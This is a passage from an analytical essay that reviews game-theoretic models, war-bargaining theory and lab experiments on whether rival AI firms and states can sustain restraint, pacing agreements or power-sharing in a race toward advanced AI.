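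If the unit of time is a year instead of a decade, every rate in the example is ten times as high and every lag is a tenth as long. The 2.7 years in the table become about three months, and to deter cheating, the disaster has to be ten times as likely to strike in any given month. Rapid progress therefore makes an agreement on pace harder to sustain, even if nobody expects to achieve permanent dominance.

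Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models. That would shorten or remove the lag.

### Stopping for good

In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops developing the technology can never start again, and that the danger comes from developing the technology rather than from having it. Once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep earning from what they have built.

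If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither will develop its technology past a certain ceiling in any equilibrium. At that ceiling, a little more development, with the rival's technology frozen, would raise profit at a slower rate than it raises the hazard. A firm left racing alone there would stop, and because its rival knows this, the rival can safely stop first. Backward reasoning made the price cartel collapse when the last round was known, but here it supports restraint, because both firms know of a point beyond which neither wants to continue alone.

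This protection is weaker if a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. In one example, the hazard is so high that a race would last one unit of time on average before disaster, and both firms would stop at once if they could see each other. If the average delay is more than 15 units, both firms racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. If it is shorter, every equilibrium ends with the firms stopping, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the ceiling. Detection can be this slow because stopping is worth so much to a firm, which is safe from then on if it survives until its rival notices.

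Distrust does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next allow for a rival that will never stop under any circumstances, whether or not that makes sense. With the same hazard, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is rational, which is odds of 0.09 to 1. The results then depend on the average delay in a surprising way:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Equilibria |
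|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Rational firms may stop at once or may never stop |
| Between about 0.56 and 2.3 units | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| Less than about 0.56 units | Rational firms can stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever has an upper limit |

Faster detection initially hurts because it shortens the dangerous wait for proof that the other firm has stopped. When detection is slow, that wait is so long that two rational firms can both stop on the same date without proof. When detection is faster, each prefers to keep going until it has proof, so neither stops. A firm becomes willing to stop first only when detection is fast enough for it to be confident that a rational rival will soon notice and follow. Even with instant detection, the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 30% at these odds.

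If each firm thinks the other is at least 12% likely to be rational, the bad middle range disappears. These percentages are low because the danger is extreme, and firms would need more trust in each other if it were milder. The result is still a reason for caution about weak inspection schemes, because inspections that let firms confirm each other's restraint only slowly could, under some conditions, leave them worse off than no inspections. The same model favors inspections that are fast enough.

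### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each player prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Two players in a trust dilemma can therefore keep an agreement if each is confident enough that the other will, which is not possible in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

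RAND, an American research organization, has a model that can produce either game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated path. The first to build AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country on the baseline path has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

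(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a trust dilemma if c is larger than the left-hand side.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%. This is worth 24 to it, which is 30% of the 80-point difference between winning and losing. The countries can agree to hold back only if they put the shared harm above 24. B is positive because the loser also benefits from adopting AGI. If the loser got nothing, the threshold would be 30. If losing meant subjugation, which a government might value at −100, the threshold would be 60.

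In this model, a country has no reason to hold back alone, however great the danger, because both countries bear the full cost c once either accelerates. This relies on the strong assumption that a second reckless project adds no danger. If it did, a country would have some reason to hold back even against a racing rival, as in Fudenberg and Koh's high-hazard region.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives and collect returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If one country accelerates, the other can punish it by accelerating too, but only if AGI has not arrived yet. Suppose c is 10 and the other numbers are unchanged, so that the countries would face a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. Suppose also that each country earns 2 a year if both hold back, 1 if both accelerate, and 3 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of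 arriving each year, the threat of punishment sustains restraint. If the chance is 50%, it does not, because a defector is too likely to win before the other country can respond. The model keeps this chance constant. If the chance instead rose as AI improved, an agreement would be harder to sustain in its later years.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly every economically relevant field, would be in a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. Based on expert surveys, they assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. They measure the cost of disaster, C, against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. A "winner's advantage" runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, the only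 winner-take-all case, where the loser gets nothing.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races against one that pauses has an 82% chance of winning. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a trust dilemma. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds fall if the outcome is less predictable, because cutting corners then improves a state's chance of winning by less. If the lone racer's chance of winning drops to 68%, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

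A gap in capability can lead the weaker state to reject a mutual pause that the stronger state would accept. If the stronger state has a 73% chance of winning when both pause, it accepts a pause once C reaches about 0.4. The weaker state accepts only once C reaches 2.8, because racing is its best chance of overtaking the stronger one.

These results show that a pause can be stable even if the winner takes everything, but not that governments see the stakes this way. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and point to polls, expert statements and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. None of this evidence measures C for the people who would decide whether to pause. The model is also one-off, so it leaves out cheating during a pause and the response to it.

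*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes the strongest claim for a trust dilemma. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, making the race between states winner-take-all. It argues that the same assumption makes racing disastrous. Rivals might attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to overpower the world's armies would be a mortal danger if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed to build it would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who ran it might come to rule their own country.

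The paper illustrates this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do the same. But that threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be 50% confident, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons for thinking the prize is worth less than it looks, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is, so how much less it is worth is a guess.

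In one of their examples, a little distrust is enough to start a race. The United States believes it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States doesn't do so first. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it builds the system, preferring a 10% chance of extinction to a 20% chance of Chinese dominance. Verification that lowered its estimate of the chance that China would build one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

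### When the winner takes everything

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has no winner, so its payoffs differ in kind from a decisive strategic advantage. In the worked case with a hazard of 0.75, a defector that stays hidden for 2.7 years, the maximum tolerable lag, earns about 14% more than if its rival were level with it. The rival earns about 23% less than if it had kept up, but it stays in business.

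Part of Fudenberg and Koh's analysis does carry over. They prove that, for a wide range of profit functions and a limited hazard, the threat of an endless race sustains pacing whenever pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together. The size of the prize for getting ahead doesn't affect this result, because a defector's rival sees the defection at once and can match its speed, so the defector never gets ahead. Those who expect recursive self-improvement to decide the race doubt that a rival could match the leader's speed, and secrecy would delay the rival's response.

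If two evenly matched firms can race until one wins everything, each is choosing between pacing and an even chance of the prize. In the earlier worked example, an even chance of the smaller prize is worth 90, less than the 100 from colluding, so the firms prefer to pace even if racing carries no risk of disaster. An even chance of the larger prize is worth 900, so they prefer to pace only if the race has at least an 89% chance of ending in disaster.

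The result that a high hazard protects pacing at any lag is more fragile. It holds because a little extra capability adds less to profit than the danger takes away. A final step that secured dominance would add far more, and the winner could then stop and let safety catch up. At a hazard of 1.1 per decade, which is enough to deter secret racing in the worked case, a two-year secret bid for dominance has about a 20% chance of ending in disaster. If the bid were otherwise sure to succeed, and ignoring the delay, it would be worth making as soon as dominance was worth 25% more than continued pacing.

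*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that split a market according to the gap between their technologies. A parameter γ sets how strongly a lead affects the split. At γ = 0 the firms always share equally, and as γ grows the contest approaches winner-take-all, where even a tiny lead captures nearly the whole market. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the hazard starts at 0.2 and rises as the technology advances. Two evenly matched firms are sure to stop at a ceiling, which is the point where the hazard reaches 0.3 + γ/2. By then the accumulated chance of disaster is 22% at γ = 0, 78% at γ = 1 and 94% at γ = 2. At the highest values of γ, firms may stop before the ceiling because one gives up and lets the other win. But the hazard at the ceiling rises without limit as the contest approaches winner-take-all.

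A forum post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, starts from the extreme case. Whoever builds superintelligence first can defeat or prevent every later one. If only one side builds, it is sure to be first, and the only question is whether it keeps control. Let winning be worth W, let disaster be as bad as −D, and let a world in which nobody builds count as zero. Building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below

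W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a mutual pause is stable when the risk of disaster is above 10%. The cutoff rises to 50% if disaster is only as bad as winning is good, and to 90% for someone who values winning nine times as much as avoiding disaster.

The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, which seems to answer the common argument that neither side can accept coming second. But the worse losing would be, the more confident each side must be that the other will pause. Suppose the chance of disaster is 15%, winning is worth 1 and disaster is worth −9. If losing is worth −1, each side should pause if it is at least 63% confident that the other will. If losing is worth −5, it needs to be 84% confident. The pause is still stable in principle, but even a modest suspicion of cheating could end it.

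So restraint is possible even when the prize is enormous. It depends on how the players value the prize compared with the disaster, and how likely they think the disaster is. A government leader or chief executive who expects to die in the disaster may hold back even when the risk is fairly low. A company that counts only its profits treats human extinction as no worse than bankruptcy, so for the larger prize it would accept a risk that nobody else would. A company convinced that only it can build the system safely may see no danger in its own attempt, even if it thinks everyone else's are very dangerous.

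The danger also has to be one that restraint can remove. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a risk that persists after development stops. Firms then respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than to its current level. A uniformly higher risk prolongs the race, because firms that may not survive anyway have less to protect.

Like the prize, the danger mainly affects agreements about the pace of development. It gives AI companies no reason to keep prices high unless a price war would push them into faster, riskier development.

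## Bargaining over dominance: promises, shared gains and threats of sabotage

Rivals who see that one of them might win everything could agree in advance to split the winnings. In the earlier worked example, the larger prize was worth 200 a year to the winner, while colluding was worth 10 to each member. If both members promised that the winner would hand over half, each could expect 100 a year whoever won, and neither would have much reason to break away first.

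The trouble is that the winner could ignore its promise. If its advantage is really decisive, nobody is left who can make it pay.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists have studied this difficulty mainly in connection with war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen when, because fighting is costly, there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to agree on one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement, which is a commitment problem. A commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides know everything relevant and their motives never change.

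Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

Fearon considers a change in relative power a more common cause of war than the advantage of shooting first. A rising state can promise to keep treating its rival well, but once it is stronger it can demand better terms, and no court will stop it. The rival may therefore attack early, even if it never expects to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

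Two AI powers could bargain over dominance even if it can't be divided. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that a war over an indivisible prize is in effect a destructive lottery, and that both sides would do better to hold a peaceful one with the same odds. The two AI powers could toss a coin for the right to build superintelligence. But the loser would have every reason to reject the result while it still could, so bargaining over an indivisible prize is a commitment problem too.

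### A numerical example

Suppose two equally strong states share benefits worth 100 a year, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. A war would permanently destroy 20% of the benefits and give the rest to the winner. With an even chance of winning, each state expects 40 a year from a war, worth 400 today. A lasting equal split is worth 500 to each, so they stay at peace.

Now suppose both know that from next year, AI will raise one state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 90%. Fighting will then be worth 72 a year to the rising state, so it will accept no less, and the declining state can keep at most 28. The rising state can offer all 100 this year, but it can't credibly promise more than 28 a year after that. Its best offer is therefore worth

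100 + 0.9 × 28/0.1 = 352.

The declining state attacks now, because that is worth 400. Both states end up worse off than under an equal split they could rely on, which would have given each 500.

Powell's condition for war between very patient states is

Δ(1−d) > d,

where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. Here the left side is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the right side is 0.2.

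A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. If the rising state were certain to win next year without losses, the most it could credibly offer would be this year's 100. The declining state would then attack now if its chance of winning were above 12.5%.

A slower shift makes peace easier to keep. Suppose the same 40 points arrive in four yearly steps of 10. If the declining state can bargain its rival down to the least the rival would accept, waiting is worth about 528 to the declining state, so it doesn't attack. If the rising state dictates the terms, waiting is worth at most 388, and the declining state attacks. Gradual AI progress therefore helps to preserve accommodation but doesn't guarantee it, much as in Wiseman's model of price wars.

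Keeping the balance level can also be too expensive. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if it would otherwise have to pay forever to deter its rival. In the example, peace is worth 50 a year to each state and war is worth 40. If each had to spend more than 10 a year on AI to stay level, and victory would end that expense, both would prefer war.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and claims that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of preemptive war before one state develops it. Fearon himself is less worried. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he expects AI to give its owner only limited leverage over a nuclear-armed state, in which case the shift in power that his argument requires might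 never happen.

### Breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks the shift could come within months. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that a treaty between the United States and China to restrain AI would be very unstable if the race was close. The danger, which he calls "breakout", is that a country that had agreed to hold back could start a crash program, reach superintelligence first and gain a decisive advantage. Each side would be tempted to do this and would fear that the other was about to. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads. Cheating would have gained either of them little, because the other could still have destroyed it.

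The argument is strongest for an agreement that stops both sides just short of superintelligence, since a defector then needs very little time to reach it. If the rival needs four months to discover a crash program, the agreement offers no protection against one that takes three months, but a two-year program leaves the rival 20 months to catch up or interfere. So an agreement could be more stable if it stopped development earlier or limited the computing power that a defector could use. Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on a defector breaking out faster than its rival can respond, and the commitment problem alone doesn't establish that.

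His own plan also relies on promises. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he expects the leading American labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort backed by an alliance of democracies. The alliance would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a commitment not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they would give up their superintelligence projects. But once the alliance had superintelligence, the other countries could do little if it broke its word. Even so, a country that had already lost the race might accept the offer, but a close rival would have good reason to refuse.

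Aschenbrenner models the alliance on the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The precedent is awkward because the United States cut off most of the cooperation in 1946, after the bomb had been built.

### Sharing technology with the laggard

As a remedy, Fearon suggests that the rising state limit its new strength or transfer some of it to its rival. In the numerical example, suppose it gives away enough technology that its chance of winning rises to 83% instead of 90%. Its best offer is then worth 400 to the declining state, just enough to prevent an attack. The rising state keeps about 600, more than the 400 it would get if its rival attacked.

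In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leader can keep a laggard out of an AI race in this way. In their model, two states decide each period whether to do research. Discoveries bring immediate benefits, but research can cause accidents that harm both states. Any discovery may be "transformative AI", which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the other state.

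Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either cheats, they go back to racing. If both keep the deal, the leader is sure to win, the laggard gets technology without paying for the research, and there are fewer accidents.

Whether the deal holds depends on how far apart the two states are. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind will either accept the deal or drop out of the race without one. If the benefits are larger, it may keep researching no matter how far behind it falls. In that case, the states can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is very close would rather try to overtake, and a leader that is very far ahead would stop sharing because it has too little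 to fear.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. The laggard defects if the gap is one, and the leader defects if it is three or more. Each state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery per period, so a gap of two is about five periods of work. In some other cases, the deal works across a wider range of gaps. Such a range exists when discoveries come often enough, each is unlikely to be the decisive one, ordinary advances are moderately valuable, and the stakes of winning are high.

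That last condition is surprising, because a bigger prize usually makes defection more tempting. Here it also makes the leader more afraid of losing, and therefore more willing to give something up for certainty. In the example, the loser loses 4 per period. When Stafford and Trager reduce this to 1, the leader won't share, whatever the size of the gap.

Sharing technology with the laggard can sustain an agreement when cash payments would not. A laggard that receives only cash falls further behind until it is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. Both can foresee this, so the agreement unravels, as a cartel does when its members know which round is the last. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing remains credible.

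Stafford and Trager also find that some deals hold even when monitoring is poor. They consider a laggard that can do research in secret and, separately, a leader that can hide its discoveries. In both cases, sharing still works under some conditions, for example if transformative AI is far off or accidents are damaging enough to deter the laggard from secret research.

The result doesn't carry over easily to a decisive advantage, though. In the model, the loser keeps benefiting from its accumulated technology forever, but a winner with total dominance could take those benefits away. The laggard's threat to resume racing also stops working once the leader has won. The deal is less believable if losing means being at the winner's mercy than if it only means being poorer and weaker.

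Nuclear technology fits the milder case. Stafford and Trager's main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. Their model includes only the two competitors. They acknowledge that a deal which slows useful discoveries could hurt people outside it, so technology sharing can be a form of collusion.

### When half is nearly enough

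Sharing is easier if the winner doesn't care much about the second half of the prize. A person with half the world's resources could already buy almost anything, and having twice as much might add little. This makes a gamble for dominance less attractive. If someone values half the world 95% as much as all of it, and a failed gamble would leave them with nothing, they should risk a secure half only when their chance of getting everything is above 95%.

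When extra resources matter less to a side the more it already has, keeping a promise to share them is also a smaller sacrifice. Suppose each side values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much. In the numerical example, the declining state now prefers to wait, because waiting is worth about 63 on this scale and attacking only 45. But if its rival is about to become certain of winning without losses, the declining state still attacks unless it can count on keeping a share afterwards.

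That share doesn't have to be very large. If the value each side gets rises with the square root of its share, the declining state would accept all of this year's benefits plus about 15% of those after its rival's victory. The winner would then lose only about 8% of what total control is worth to it. If both sides valued every unit equally, the declining state would need a third, and the winner would lose a third of the value.

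So the winner might keep its word out of decency, or because the extra gain wasn't worth even a small risk of resistance. But the declining state has to judge this in advance, and it may know little about the people who will control its rival's AI. The argument is also much weaker for a ruler who wants more than anyone else has, or who regards any independent rival as a danger, because such a ruler may value the second half of the world more than the first.

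### Joint ownership

Rivals can avoid relying on the winner's goodwill if they own the winning project together from the start. Companies could merge or exchange shares, and governments could build one system that none of them could operate alone. The gains would then belong to all the partners, so no winner would have to hand over part of them later.

A joint project works only if joint ownership includes joint control. A government that has a right to half the profits but can't stop its partner from seizing the computers still depends on a promise. Every partner also learns how the most advanced system works. If one of them can copy the model and run it elsewhere, the merger makes a breakout easier.

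In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a one-sided promise to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The promise addressed the danger of a late race in which both sides cut corners on safety. But the charter did not require the rival to share its gains. OpenAI itself would also decide whether the rival was close enough and shared its values, and a company that cared mainly about its own position would find reasons to think that no rival qualified.

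A merger of all the leaders would solve the problem of defection by making their collusion complete. The public would benefit only if someone outside the merged project could hold it to account.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a looser arrangement in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Their "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies would join for access to lucrative markets and government resources. That access would give members a reason to stay, but it would matter much less to a member that expected to dominate those markets anyway.

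### The threat of sabotage

If promises can't restrain the winner, rivals can try to stop anyone from winning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect sabotage from its rivals, ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the major AI powers. In terms of the incentive constraint, sabotage lowers the chance that defection succeeds and lets rivals respond before the defector is too strong to punish.

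Sabotage would have to be very reliable to deter a bid for a huge prize. In the earlier worked example, suppose a defector is certain to win unless its rivals intervene. To make defection unprofitable, the rivals need at least a 56% chance of stopping it if the prize is the smaller one, and about a 96% chance if it is the larger one. The 96% figure would fall to 75% if a successful attack also destroyed property worth 500 to the defector.

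Root (2026) reaches a less reassuring result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper. Root first models competition between the United States and China as a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes makes the situation more competitive and less stable. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes accumulating dangers that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control.

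Sabotage is central to both papers, but Root's result doesn't confirm that deterrence works. When deterrence works, the threat of sabotage prevents a bid for dominance, so nobody has to carry out the sabotage. In Root's one-off equilibrium, both countries sabotage each other. That might stop either from becoming dominant, but they would hardly be accommodating each other.

A threat is more believable if the attacker would lose little by carrying it out, but this also makes attacking more tempting when nobody has made a bid for dominance. Better planning may not remove this tension. Powell's condition likewise implies that states will fight over smaller shifts in power when fighting destroys less. If war destroys 20% of the benefits, patient states fight when they expect power to shift by more than 25 percentage points. If an attack destroys only 5%, a shift of just over 5 points is enough.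 His model concerns wars that settle a dispute for good, whereas sabotage may only delay a rival, so the exact figures don't apply to sabotage.

#### Detection and red lines

A state has to notice a rival's bid for dominance before it can respond with sabotage or force. A large data center is hard to hide, but seeing one doesn't show whether the researchers inside are close to a breakthrough. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about a rival's progress, whether or not it is true. A state might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely, and a government close to superintelligence has reason to keep its progress secret because proof of it would invite an attack.

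Even with good information, the states would need some idea of what counts as going too far. Mueller notes that a precise red line can make a threat more credible but lets an opponent move safely up to it. A vague one might discourage an opponent from coming near, but it leaves more room for misunderstanding. Leaders also dislike binding themselves in advance, and American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to enforce red lines in the past decade. If AI improves steadily, each step towards dominance may look too small to justify an attack.

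#### Escalation and retaliation

Mueller writes about how to deter attacks on AI projects, but many of the difficulties he describes for defenders help saboteurs. The victim of a quiet cyberattack may not know whom to punish. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept retaliation in kind, since it has less to lose. But attacks small enough to hide may do too little damage. Mueller thinks crippling the extensive American AI industry with missiles would take more than a few low-casualty strikes, and an attack on that scale could lead to a major war.

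If each side hardens its data centers and spreads them out, sabotage becomes less likely to succeed, which weakens the deterrent against a bid for dominance. Deliberately leaving them vulnerable would reassure rivals, but Mueller points out that this would be hard to arrange in an industry as large and redundant as America's, most of which is privately owned. It would also expose the data centers to attackers who had no interest in preventing dominance.

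In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that preparing cyberattacks on data centers is clearly beneficial, even as part of such a plan. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States build resilience rather than try to win the race or slow it. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A state that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less to fear from the peace that followed. In the numerical example, defenses that preserved a 17% chance of winning instead of 10% would remove the state's reason to attack. Unlike a gift of technology, these defenses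 wouldn't require the rising state's consent, but they would help only if they still worked against its best systems.

### What companies can do that states cannot

Two AI companies that merge or exchange shares can enforce the terms against each other in court, provided that the law allows the deal. This addresses the commitment problem much better than any treaty between two governments. Courts won't enforce an agreement to fix prices or divide customers, so companies can bind themselves most reliably by combining openly, which is also what antitrust authorities are most likely to notice.

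Both states and companies can share technology. A company could license an older model to a competitor that stayed out of the race for the next one, though that deal might be an illegal restraint of trade. Sabotage is mainly an option for states. Mueller considers it possible that AI companies would attack their commercial rivals, but a company that bombed or hacked a competitor would face prosecution as well as retaliation. It could more safely tell its government that the competitor was close to dominance, and let the government inspect the project or take it over.

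All of this assumes that the winning company still has to obey the law. If its AI let the company defy the government, its partners' shares would be no more enforceable than a treaty, and the other companies would have the same reason as a declining state to act before that happened.

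## Experiments and war games on rivalry for a large prize

The models so far assume that players correctly work out what defection is worth to them. Laboratory experiments can show whether people respond to temptation as the models' players do. War games can show what people do when they imagine running a government or an AI company. These studies are informative about temptation, innovation and racing, but much less so about permanent dominance, because none of them varied the size or duration of a decisive prize.

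### Temptation and patience

In theory, collusion is no safer when the members' discount factor is far above the critical value δ* than when it is just above it. Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, tested whether people behave this way. Pairs of participants played as firms that take turns setting a price. In the basic game, the firms share a profit of 50 if both charge the monopoly price of 5. A firm that undercuts to 4 takes 48 for itself until its rival responds. Bruttel changed the payoffs so that δ* was higher in one version than in the other, but low enough in both for collusion to be worthwhile. Participants still broke collusion significantly more often when δ* was higher.

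So people may give in to a temptation even when doing so isn't worthwhile, and do so more often as it comes closer to being worthwhile. A growing prize could therefore weaken an agreement between AI powers before it is large enough to make a calculating member leave. In the earlier worked example, a bid for the smaller prize was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 44%, but some people would probably try at 35%.

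Patience also supports collusion in the laboratory. Bruttel describes an experiment by Feinberg and Husted (1993) in which participants colluded more often when future profits were worth more. In another, by Chincarini (2003), participants used trigger strategies, which answer a defection by ending cooperation, only when the game was likely enough to continue, and even then only about 30% of the time. Most of the models above rely on this threat, so they may overstate how harshly a betrayed partner would respond.

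### Colluding while innovating

In theory, innovation can undermine collusion by shortening its expected life. Smyth (2019), in *An Experiment on Innovation and Collusion*, first looked for a connection in real cases. Of 50 price-fixing conspiracies that American authorities prosecuted in manufacturing between 1972 and 1982, 37 (74%) were in industries that spent less than average on research and development. That share is only modestly higher than the 64% of all industries in the data that spent less than average. Cartels might also cut research once they succeed, and the ones that get caught may not be typical.

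To separate cause from effect, Smyth ran an experiment with 240 students at two American universities, in groups of four that stayed together for 25 periods. At the start of each period, participants could each buy up to 20 attempts at developing a new product. Anyone who succeeded had a monopoly on that product for one period. Those who failed competed to sell an identical standard product and could discuss prices by chat ("can we all agree on $9?"). Each attempt had a 5% chance of success in the low-innovation groups and a 15% or 25% chance in the others.

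The chance of innovating shouldn't have affected prices among the sellers left in the standard market, since they faced the same customers and costs in every treatment. But average prices there were higher in the low-innovation groups:

| Sellers in the standard market | Extra price in low-innovation groups | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.05 | 0.721 |
| 3 | $0.09 | 0.090 |
| 4 | $0.10 | 0.010 |

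The amounts are in experimental dollars. Only the result for four sellers is statistically clear, and it is small, about a tenth of the gap between the competitive price of $8.25 and the monopoly price of $9.26.

Smyth attributes the difference to practice. Participants in the low-innovation groups spent at least 90% of their time in the standard market, compared with 48% to 73% in the other groups, so they had more chances to learn to fix prices. Each additional period with all four sellers in the same market was associated with an average price about 1.6 cents higher. Participants who often held a monopoly seemed to care less about building cooperation for the periods when they didn't. AI companies that keep overtaking each other might likewise struggle to establish collusion, even if none of them is tempted by dominance.

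Successful price fixing didn't make participants innovate less. On average, they spent about two cents more on innovation for each extra dollar of market profit. This fits the earlier argument that companies could fix prices while still racing to make discoveries.

The prize in Smyth's experiment was a one-period monopoly. An innovator charging the monopoly price earned $4.34, over twenty times what each of four competing sellers would earn in a period. The monopoly did the other sellers no harm and, if anything, helped them, because they had one fewer competitor. Smyth varied the chance of winning the prize but not its size or duration, so the result provides little evidence about a breakthrough that would put everyone else out of business.

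### Racing for a prize of 100

The closest experiment to an AI race is reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026). The main analysis covers 338 of the 471 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player who chose Safe moved forward one step, and a player who chose Unsafe moved forward one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

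Whoever was ahead at the end received a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only winners, including those who tied, risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always played Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who had played it less often.

The payoffs show how strong the temptation was. For a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player could expect to earn:

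| Strategy | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players do much better by holding back together than by racing. But either could raise its expected earnings by at least two-thirds with a single Unsafe move if the other didn't respond. A rival who copied the move would catch up one round later, unless the race ended first. At 10% risk, the players don't really face a dilemma, because they do slightly better by racing together than by holding back together.

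Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. The first was that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The second was that people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would be related to how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction: participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

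The 10% group played Unsafe 64% of the time, but the difference from the other groups is only just significant (p = 0.049) and may not be due to the risk level. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after recruiting the others, and 69% of it came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. With controls for nationality and other characteristics, the direct effect of the risk level was no longer significant.

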